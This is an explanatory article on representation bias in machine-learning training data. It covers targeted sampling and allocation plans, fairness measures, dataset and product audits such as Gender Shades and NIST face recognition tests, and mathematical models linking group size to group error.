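# Sampling training data for demographic, linguistic and geographic diversity: methods, limits and evidence on fairness

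## What representation bias is and the choices made in building a training set

Representation bias occurs when a training set contains too little data, or too narrow a range of data, from some of the people or places a machine-learning system will serve. The system then usually works well overall but badly for particular groups, meaning parts of the population defined by an attribute such as sex, ethnicity, age, language or region. One remedy is targeted sampling, which means deliberately collecting or labelling extra examples from chosen groups, languages or places. Whether it works depends a good deal on why the system fails a group, and a shortage of data is only one possible reason.

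### How a model learns, and what an average leaves out

Most of the systems discussed here use supervised learning, which means they learn from labelled examples. Engineers gather inputs (photographs, recordings, hospital records) and pair each with a label that gives the right answer. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average difference between its predictions and the labels, across the whole set, as small as possible. The engineers then test the model on examples they held back from training.

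Training minimises the average error across all examples, so if 9,000 of 10,000 examples come from one group, that group has 90% of the weight in the average. A model that has to compromise between groups will tend to favour the larger one. It also has fewer examples of the smaller group to learn from. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that perfect sampling does not remove this problem. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a random sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for it.

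Test scores have the same weakness. A system's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy for each group, weighted by population share (the group's share of the people the system will serve). Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for 90% of its users and 65% of the time for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 65, or 92%. Someone who sees only the 92% cannot know that the error rate is seven times as high for the smaller group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a system gets all 90 test examples from one group right and all 10 from another group wrong but still scores 90%. Disaggregated evaluation reveals such differences by reporting performance for each group separately. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender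 and age.

A shortage of data does not always produce errors. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which models learned to classify points in a picture as inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the models drew the outline straight across the gap. They misclassified 54% of the cat's points in that region as background, compared with fewer than 5% over the whole picture. Removing a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4 percentage points. The missing data mattered only where the models could not infer the pattern from the remaining points. Underrepresentation may therefore do little harm to a group whose examples follow the same pattern as everyone else's.

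### Faults that more data may not cure

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the limits of collecting more data with two hypothetical engineers. The first finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The second is building a model to predict the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to past candidates. The model rates women lower, and collecting many more records of women doesn't help. The ratings were skewed, and the new records came from the same source and had the same skew.

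A large enough training set averages out random label errors, but when errors fall more heavily on one group, more data from that group brings in more of the same errors. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how much harm such errors do by relabelling a random 25% of the sick patients in one group of each medical image set as healthy. They then trained models on the altered labels and tested them on correct ones. The harm depended on how easily software could tell the groups apart from the image alone. Sex, for example, is hard to identify from photographs of the retina but easy to identify from chest X-rays. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to tell apart. Where they were hard to tell apart, accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount, because the models applied to everyone the pattern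 they had learned mostly from correct labels. If that explanation is right, targeted sampling that raises a mislabelled group's share of the data could reduce accuracy for that group, because a smaller proportion of the labels would be correct.

A badly chosen target is a different fault, since every label can be accurate and still record the wrong thing. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted future health costs, and because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them at the same level of illness. Adding more records of Black patients would only have made the predictions of their costs more precise. Correcting the disparity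 would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Disaggregated evaluation can miss this fault. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. They propose a check, run before any large collection effort, that estimates from a small sample how many examples a model would need to learn each group's pattern for a given target. On 1,024 patient records, balanced by race, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed clearly when the target was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This suggests changing the target rather than the sample.

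Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It overlaps with representation bias but is not the same thing. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) separate two forms in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets. In one, the model is used in a setting absent from training, such as a new hospital. In the other, every group appears in training but the proportions change. Targeted sampling works well for changed proportions. It helps with a new setting only if someone knows in advance where the system will be used and can collect data there. Extra patients of a given ethnicity from the old hospital may not prepare a model for the new hospital's scanners. Representation bias can also occur without distribution shift, as with a group that makes up 5% of a perfect random sample.

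Some groups also need different models. Suresh and Guttag cite HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders. A single simple model of diabetic complications may therefore not suit any group well, even if the training data includes equal numbers of patients from each.

### Three decisions

Anyone who builds a training set chooses which examples to collect, deliberately or by default. The default is usually what Shahbazi and colleagues call "found data", which somebody else gathered for another purpose. Found data have the same gaps in coverage as their source. Data from a smartphone app under-represent older and poorer people, and a hospital archive includes only patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to examine. Where raw data are plentiful but labels are expensive, the builder must choose which examples to label.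 The variety of examples matters as well as their number, because a thousand recordings from one city may represent a language's speakers less well than three hundred from ten regions.

The second decision is who or what labels the data. Labels may come from annotators (people paid or recruited for the task), specialists such as radiologists, or software. Jones and Glocker describe a hypothetical dataset in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, less accurately in some languages than in others. The labels could then be less accurate for one group of patients even if the images were perfectly balanced across groups.

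Another choice is how to assign demographic labels, which record who belongs to which group. People may state their own group, annotators may judge it from a face or a voice, or software may predict it, and all three methods produce errors. Without labels, nobody can count the examples from each group or report its results separately. The choice of categories also affects which disparities can be measured. *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis software, found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so examining sex and skin tone only separately would have understated the problem. Combining categories leaves fewer examples in each group. For example, four ethnic categories, two sexes and two marital statuses make 16 groups, and 10,000 examples divided equally among them leave 625 each.

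### Four sampling plans

People often ask for "representative" training data, a term that *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) describes as overloaded and without a generally accepted definition. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), it can mean that the data match the population's proportions or that they include enough examples to predict accurately for every relevant group. These two meanings lead to different training sets.

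Choosing between them means choosing an allocation, the share of the training set that comes from a group. For example, the budget might be 10,000 labelled examples and the group might be 10% of the population.

| Plan | Examples from the group | Examples from everyone else | What fixes the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 9,000 | The group's population share |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | The same count for each group |
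| Oversampled, here threefold | 3,000 | 7,000 | Population share times a chosen factor |
| Adaptive | Not known in advance | The remainder | Errors measured after each round |

An oversampling factor of one gives the proportional plan, and in this example a factor of five gives the equal plan. When the total is fixed, each extra example from the small group displaces one from the large group, so the equal plan removes 4,000 of the majority's 9,000 examples. Many real projects add examples without removing any. A gain can then reflect both the larger training set and the changed proportions, so experiments that hold the total constant are easier to interpret. Which allocation gives the lowest error is a mathematical question with its own literature.

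Shahbazi and colleagues also describe a more modest goal, a minimum count for every group regardless of the size of the others. In a set of 1,000 people, a minimum of 100 per group requires 100 women, while a ratio of at least 80 women for every 100 men requires 445. The proportional plan above would easily meet the minimum, but its ratio of 11 to 100 is far below the required 80 to 100.

The adaptive plan uses the model's measured errors to decide how many examples to take from each group. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) repeatedly find the group for which the current model does worst, draw a labelled example from that group, and update the model with it. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) addresses the same task under a fixed sampling budget and allocates more of it to the harder groups. A collector working in rounds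 might start with 2,000 examples drawn in proportion to group size, find an error rate of 25% in the small group and 8% elsewhere, take most of the next 1,000 examples from the small group, and measure again.

The plan requires held-out test examples from every group at every round, and error rates measured on small test sets are imprecise. With 100 test examples and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The plan could also use up the sampling budget on a group that is hard for reasons other than a lack of data, such as blurred images, without improving the results. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest drawing some of the examples from the whole population.

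Reweighting is the cheaper alternative to all four, because it makes a group's existing examples count for more in training instead of collecting new ones. If a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only 200 of 10,000 examples, or 2%, each of its examples gets a weight of five. That corrects the balance on average, but 200 people now stand in for 1,000, and anything unusual about them also counts five times. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, found that reweighting can help when a group is scarce, though less than a well-allocated training set does. "Oversampling" in software manuals often means copying existing examples, which is closer to reweighting than to collecting new data.

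### Fairness outcomes

Three measures recur in studies of these plans. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group. Demographic parity means that a system approves, selects or flags the same proportion of each group.

Fairness measures can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a test detects it perfectly. The accuracy gap and the worst-group error are both zero, yet the test flags one group twice as often as the other. Conversely, a test that flags nobody treats both groups at the same rate but is useless because it misses every case.

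A performance gap between groups does not prove that the sampling was bad. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform differently across groups whose underlying health or circumstances differ. Similarly, *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that when a disease looks different in medical images of different groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. In such cases, extra data may narrow the gap without closing it.

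A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the better-served group. The system in the earlier example is 95% accurate for the large group and 65% accurate for the small one, a gap of 30 points. If a change cut the large group's accuracy to 80% and left the small group's at 65%, the gap would halve to 15 points, but nobody would be better served and overall accuracy would drop from 92% to 78.5%. A second change might instead take the large group to 94% and the small group to 75%. Judged by the gap, which would be 19 points, this change is worse than the first, but judged by worst-group error it is better, because the small group's errors would fall from 35% to 25%.

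Making the better-served group worse off in this way is called levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe a hypothetical cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Once further improvement for Black patients would reduce accuracy too much, the designers can still equalise the miss rates by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More cancers then go unnoticed and no Black patient benefits. Readers cannot detect this if a study reports only the gap between groups, which is a good reason to ask for each group's figures.

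### What different kinds of study can answer

Collecting new data is a popular idea for improving fairness, but there is little direct evidence on it. In *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 primary studies that tried to improve fairness by changing data. Of these, 35 reworked existing data and only six dealt with acquiring more. The imbalance is large, although the review probably missed relevant work in medicine and speech technology because its search terms centred on AI, data and fairness.

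Audits of datasets and products can show that a shortage or a gap exists, but seldom what caused it. Researchers use mathematical models to work out which allocation would be best if the models' assumptions held. In simulated collection, they hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal them as a method requests them, which allows a fair comparison of ways to spend a budget. Experiments that retrain a model on different mixes, with everything else held constant, come closest to showing whether the mix itself causes the gap. Studies of annotators and demographic labels test whether the underlying records are sound, and real collection projects show how much money and time collection takes and what consent it requires.

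## Audits of datasets and of products in use

Some audits count a dataset's examples by origin, while others run a finished product on test cases and compare its error rates by group.

### Where training pictures come from

ImageNet and Open Images are public collections of labelled photographs long used to train image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to identify each picture's country from the surrounding text and data about its web address. They could do this for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and 60% came from the top six countries, all in North America and Europe. India accounted for 2% and China for 1%. They could identify the country for a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million pictures. Of the ones they identified, about 45% came from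 the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

More than three-quarters of the images in Open Images therefore have no known location, and those with one may not be representative. They would have to be very unrepresentative to change the conclusion. For India to supply 10% of the whole collection, Indian images would have to make up about 12% of the 7 million without a known location, six times their share of those with one.

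Shankar and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on each collection. They asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures that matched particular labels and came from communities they identified with. Both classifiers were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test pictures, and the one trained on ImageNet tended to label them as chain mail. In every case the researchers examined, the face mattered most to the classifier, although unfamiliar wedding clothes might seem the obvious explanation. In a second test, on web photographs from 15 countries, scores for some labels hardly differed between countries, which fits the earlier point that a shortage does little harm to a group whose examples follow the common pattern. The detailed results are for labels with noticeable differences, so they don't show how common such failures are.

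*Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) examines the photo-sharing site Flickr, one of the main sources of such pictures. The researchers searched it for the names of 54 African countries and of four European countries chosen to match four of the African ones in population, then counted the photographs with a geotag (coordinates recording where the photographer was). Switzerland, with 8.75 million people, had 129,518 geotagged photographs, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone, which had 7,303 for 8.3 million people. Finland had about 40 times as many as the Central African Republic.

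Most of the search results had no geotag. Among results for African countries, the share with one ranged from 7% for Rwanda to 26% for Cape Verde. Swiss results had geotags more often than Sierra Leonean ones (24% against 14%), so part of the 18-fold difference reflects tagging habits. Counting all results, with or without geotags, reduces the difference to tenfold. But a country's name alone doesn't reliably show where a result came from. Only 5% of the geotagged results for "Chad", which is also an American first name, came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States.

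Visitors took many of the photographs that do exist. In samples of 2,000 geotagged pictures per country, foreigners took 2.7 times as many of the Sierra Leonean pictures as locals did, while locals took most of the Swiss ones. In the full collection, foreigners outnumbered locals by 329% for Sierra Leone and by 39% for Switzerland. These figures rely on the home location that users gave in their profiles, so an emigrant visiting family counts as a foreigner. About 90% of the sampled pictures from both Africa and Europe showed public places, and more than three-quarters were outdoors. A team that needs pictures of African kitchens is therefore unlikely to get enough by downloading more from Flickr. Naggita and colleagues recommend paying for local collection by hand where that is feasible.

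Newer datasets pair web pictures with their captions, and developers use them to train image generators. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used the captions to assign pictures in three of these datasets to countries. They sampled captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a flag. A language model picked out the place names, a search of a geographical database supplied candidate locations, and the model then chose the country. A separate classifier discarded pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the system's country labels were correct, and it identified 93% of the countries it should have found. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, so a failure to recognise their place names probably doesn't explain the results.

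The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures whose location the system could identify, while Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In the largest dataset, a country's share of the pictures correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

Between 55% and 58% of the English captions named no place. The proportion depended heavily on the subject. In the largest dataset, 17% of hotel captions and 85% of living-room captions gave no location, so the results are much better evidence about hotels than about living rooms. People may also leave out the country when writing for their neighbours, in which case the method would undercount pictures from places where most captions have a local audience.

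South America's share of the Spanish captions in a related dataset was 26.4%, so gathering captions in more languages may be an easy way to target particular regions. More pictures did not guarantee more variety. Norway had more pictures than Mexico, but they were mostly of mountains, bridges and scenic views, while the Mexican ones covered a wider range of subjects. Under a quota that only counted pictures per country, Norway would rank as better covered than Mexico.

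### Gender Shades

Companies rarely publish the data they trained a product on, so outsiders usually have to test how the product behaves. The best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software that labels photographs of faces as male or female.

To find suitable test photographs, Gender Shades first labelled two existing public test sets by skin type. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of the other, while women with darker skin made up 4.4% and 7.4% respectively. A company's product could therefore have scored well on either set while misclassifying most of the women with darker skin.

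The researchers built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. Later research has questioned how reliably anyone can read skin type from a photograph. To reduce the effect of labels that were off by one step, the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They assigned sex from names, titles and appearance. The final set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

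In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, on the portraits. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product labelled with the wrong sex.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
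| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set were African politicians, and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones were European. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so the products might have done worse on darker-skinned people because the photographs were worse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft,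 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the overall results. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the other South Africans. This is good evidence against photograph quality as the main cause, although the comparison group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A product with a true error rate of 5% would get all 27 right about a quarter of the time.

The cause remained unclear. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were scarce in the companies' training data. The skew in public test sets makes this plausible, but outsiders could not check it because none of the companies had described that data.

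### The re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. All three soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Product | Errors on all faces, 2018 (%) | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 (%) |
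|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos (not named in 2017) | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named in 2017) | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

The accuracy gap fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The gaps narrowed without errors rising for lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already close to zero. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

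The companies publicly suggested that better data had led to the improvement. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos said similar things. But none disclosed what it had added to its training set or what else it had changed.

The audit's design cannot show that targeted sampling caused these improvements, although people often credit it. The audit had no control group of similar companies that were tested at both dates and left alone in between. Amazon and Kairos cannot serve as one because nobody tested their 2017 products on these portraits. Their overall error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which hints that publicity made a difference, but the two companies might equally have started out much worse and improved just as fast.

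Even if publicity did cause the improvement, each company may have changed its data, model and thresholds at the same time. A threshold is the minimum confidence score at which a product gives an answer, and changing it can greatly alter the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%, which probably explains much of the difference, although the photographs in its replica may also have differed.

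The companies may also have tuned their products to this test. The researchers had not released the portraits, but *Gender Shades* described the set in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, as IBM did. A second balanced set of faces would have shown whether the gains extended beyond this test. Separating the effect of the training data from the other causes requires retraining experiments.

In the re-audit, fifteen months after the 2017 tests, two of the three products had error rates below 5% for darker-skinned women on the same photographs. The earlier gap therefore cannot be explained as an unavoidable result of dark skin being inherently harder for cameras to capture.

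### NIST's tests of face recognition

Labelling a face male or female is a different task from face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Recognition software can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. A stricter matching threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. In policing, false matches are the more serious error because they can lead to wrongful arrests. At least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition had been documented in the United States by March 2026.

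The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers submit voluntarily. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covers 189 algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. According to NIST (2019), some algorithms showed no such disparity when searching a large gallery for one face, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

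NIST has continued the tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* explains the current method. The testers compare high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. For each algorithm, the testers set the threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then calculate each group's rate at that threshold.

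This design removes two of the re-audit's weaknesses. A developer cannot improve its results by moving the threshold, because NIST sets it, and cannot easily tune its software to the test, because the photographs are not public. NIST still does not control the training data or the model, and its tests cannot separate the effects of the two.

The latest results still show large differences in false match rates between demographic groups. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises NIST's figures as of March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The best algorithm's false match rate ranged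 from about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) reports that another recent algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana.

Some of the difference may come from the photographs, since cameras and lighting vary by country. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name can also be counted as a false match when the software is right. Rates for narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, are based on less data and so are less precise, and the ratio of two such rates is less precise still. According to the FAS report, the chief scientist of one leading company said that in practice the company sees differences between racial groups of about 1.5 times, far below NIST's figures.

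Missed matches vary much less between groups than false matches do, and they can be more common in the group that gets fewer false matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews earlier comparisons and finds general agreement that, at a fixed threshold, African Americans get more false matches and white Americans get more missed matches. A statement that a system "works worse" for a group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error.

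Whether the disparity is shrinking depends on the measure. If two groups' error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the gap halves but the ratio stays the same. Absolute gaps in face recognition have narrowed because the technology has become so much more accurate. Ratios have followed no single trend. FAS compared successive versions from the same developers between 2018 and 2026 and found that some had reduced the disparity considerably, while others had not changed or had become worse.

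A recent independent test also suggests that accurate face recognisers are not automatically fair. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested one commercial and seven open recognisers. On photographs of 800 real people, balanced by race and sex, six of the open systems falsely matched white faces at 0.17 times the average rate and Indian faces at 1.7 times, a tenfold difference. On computer-generated faces made to look like security footage, the newest recogniser was the most accurate on still images but had the largest difference between groups on video. These results are compatible with NIST's 2019 finding that the fairest algorithms were among the most accurate, since an accurate algorithm may still be unfair.

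The 2019 NIST report stated that it did not analyze cause and effect, but NIST now names under-representation in training data as one possible reason for differences in false match rates. A 2011 study provides some circumstantial support. It found that algorithms developed in the West did better on white faces and algorithms developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces. Developers in the two regions probably trained on different mixes of faces, although they may have differed in other ways too.

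Darker skin does not seem to be the direct cause of false matches in face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments on police photographs of African American men. The pairs of different men that the software rated as most alike had nearly the same distribution of skin tones as ordinary pairs. If dark skin caused false matches, the pairs rated most alike should have had darker skin. Balancing a face dataset by skin tone alone might therefore not address whatever causes the errors.

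### Products as customers use them

Laboratory experiments on training data mostly use public models, public datasets and settings that the researchers choose. Customers use products trained on undisclosed data, with default settings and their own cameras, and only a test of the product can measure the combined effect of these conditions.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's recognition service by comparing members of the US Congress with a gallery of police photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and that the racial make-up of the gallery might explain the skew. Both objections are reasonable if the question is whether the model is biased. But a police force that kept the default would have used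 the same threshold as the ACLU, and a better-balanced training set would not have changed it.

The conditions of use can also differ between groups. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white. The photographs were often poor and the staff badly trained. Federal regulators found more false alarms in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Even software with the same error rates for every group would have produced more false accusations in the neighbourhoods where Rite Aid installed it.

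## Mathematical models of group size and group error

A team that has measured an error gap between groups needs to know how much of it more data could remove. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides such a gap into three parts, only one of which reliably shrinks with a larger training set.

### Bias, variance and noise

If we train the same kind of model on many training sets of the same size, all drawn from the same population, the models' predictions will differ for some people. Variance is the error caused by this dependence on which examples are in the training set. Bias, in its statistical sense, is the error in the models' majority prediction relative to the best possible prediction. For example, a model that can only fit straight lines will miss a curved pattern however many points it is trained on. Noise is the error that remains even with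 the best possible prediction, because people with identical recorded information, such as two patients with the same records, can have different outcomes.

A group's error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. (For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the majority verdict is wrong, because a model that disagrees with it is then right.)

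Each part has its own remedy. More examples reduce variance, so targeted sampling can help a group whose variance is high because the group has few examples. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both groups, and a more flexible one may help. Reducing noise requires recording more about each person. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information unless it does worse than the best possible predictor for at least one group (levelling down).

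Noise and bias are hard to measure separately in practice, so Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error. The curve has one term that shrinks as the number of examples grows and a constant term that combines the noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues tried this on US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40%. Extrapolating the curves gave a remaining gap of about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The opposite error, labelling a low earner as a high earner, affected 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women. The estimate for that gap with unlimited data was about 8 points, compared with the 7.8 observed, so more records of the same kind would not have reduced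 it. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay less well for women, in which case finer job categories might help more than extra people.

Hospital data gave a similar result. A model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Its error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only about 3% of the total and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves gave little reason to expect that data from more patients would help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

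A third dataset, of book reviews, looked more promising for targeted sampling. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model predicted the ratings in those reviews less accurately. The estimated floors were almost equal for the two groups, which suggests that more data could close the gap in accuracy. But both floors were close to zero, which implausibly implies that, with enough reviews, a model could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text. Chen and colleagues warn that such floors are difficult to estimate. When they held reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. However, far more than 1,939 reviews of men's books were available, so the experiment doesn't show what adding reviews of women's books to the full dataset would achieve.

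### The scaling model

Those curves count only a group's own examples, but people from other groups also teach a model things that apply to everyone. Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

error of group g ≈ s_g² × n_g^(−p) + t_g² × n^(−q) + d_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on s_g, and the exponent p sets how quickly it shrinks. If p is 1, doubling the group's examples halves the term, but if p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. The second term behaves the same way but shrinks with examples from any group. The last term, d_g, is the error that remains however many examples are added.

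A simple case shows where the terms come from. Suppose a linear formula with k inputs predicts some quantity, and the inputs have the same effect in both groups but the groups have different base levels. A group's base level must be estimated from its own examples, while examples from both groups help to estimate the shared effects. Rolf and colleagues show that the group's expected squared error is then roughly σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + k/n), where σ² is the random variation that no formula can predict. The three terms in brackets correspond to the floor, the group's own term and the shared term.

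### The allocation with the lowest average error

The population's average error is the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by the group's population share. If the total n is fixed, the shared terms and the floors are the same under every allocation, so only the first terms vary. If a_g is the fraction of the sample allocated to group g, then n_g = a_g × n, and the best allocation minimizes the sum over groups of (population share × s_g² × a_g^(−p)), with the fractions adding up to 1.

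At the best allocation, moving one example from one group to another cannot reduce the total. The benefit of one more example must therefore be the same for every group. That benefit is proportional to population share × s_g² × a_g^(−(p+1)), and setting it equal across groups gives

a_g proportional to (population share × s_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

For example, suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a group makes up 10% of the population. For both groups, p is 1 and s² is 50, and the other terms are zero.

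| Plan | Examples from the small group | Small group's error | Large group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| Lowest average error | 2,500 | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.8% |
| Equal | 5,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The plan with the lowest average error gives the small group 25% of the data, two and a half times its population share. Compared with the proportional plan, this adds 1,500 examples from the small group, which lowers that group's error by 3 percentage points and raises the large group's error by about 0.1 points. The proportional and equal plans have the same average error, but the worst-group error is five times as high under the proportional plan.

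Rolf and colleagues prove that when s_g is the same for every group, the best plan gives any group smaller than an equal share of the population at least its population share of the training data. A developer who cares only about average accuracy therefore still has a reason to oversample small groups. If a small group is also harder to learn, its best allocation is larger still. In the example, raising the small group's s² from 50 to 200 raises its best allocation from 25% to 40%.

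The size of the benefit depends on p. When p is 1, the best plan's average error is 20% lower than the proportional plan's. When p is 0.5, the best plan gives the small group about 19% of the data, and its average error is only about 3% lower than the proportional plan's, while the equal plan's is about 12% higher. When extra data reduce error slowly, the main reason to oversample is therefore to lower the small group's own error.

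The same formula also describes groups that no allocation will help. If s_g is zero for both groups and the shared term is 100/n, each group has an error of 1% under every plan, even one that includes nobody from the small group. If the small group also has a floor of 3%, its error is 4% and the other group's is 1%, and this gap of 3 points is the same under any allocation.

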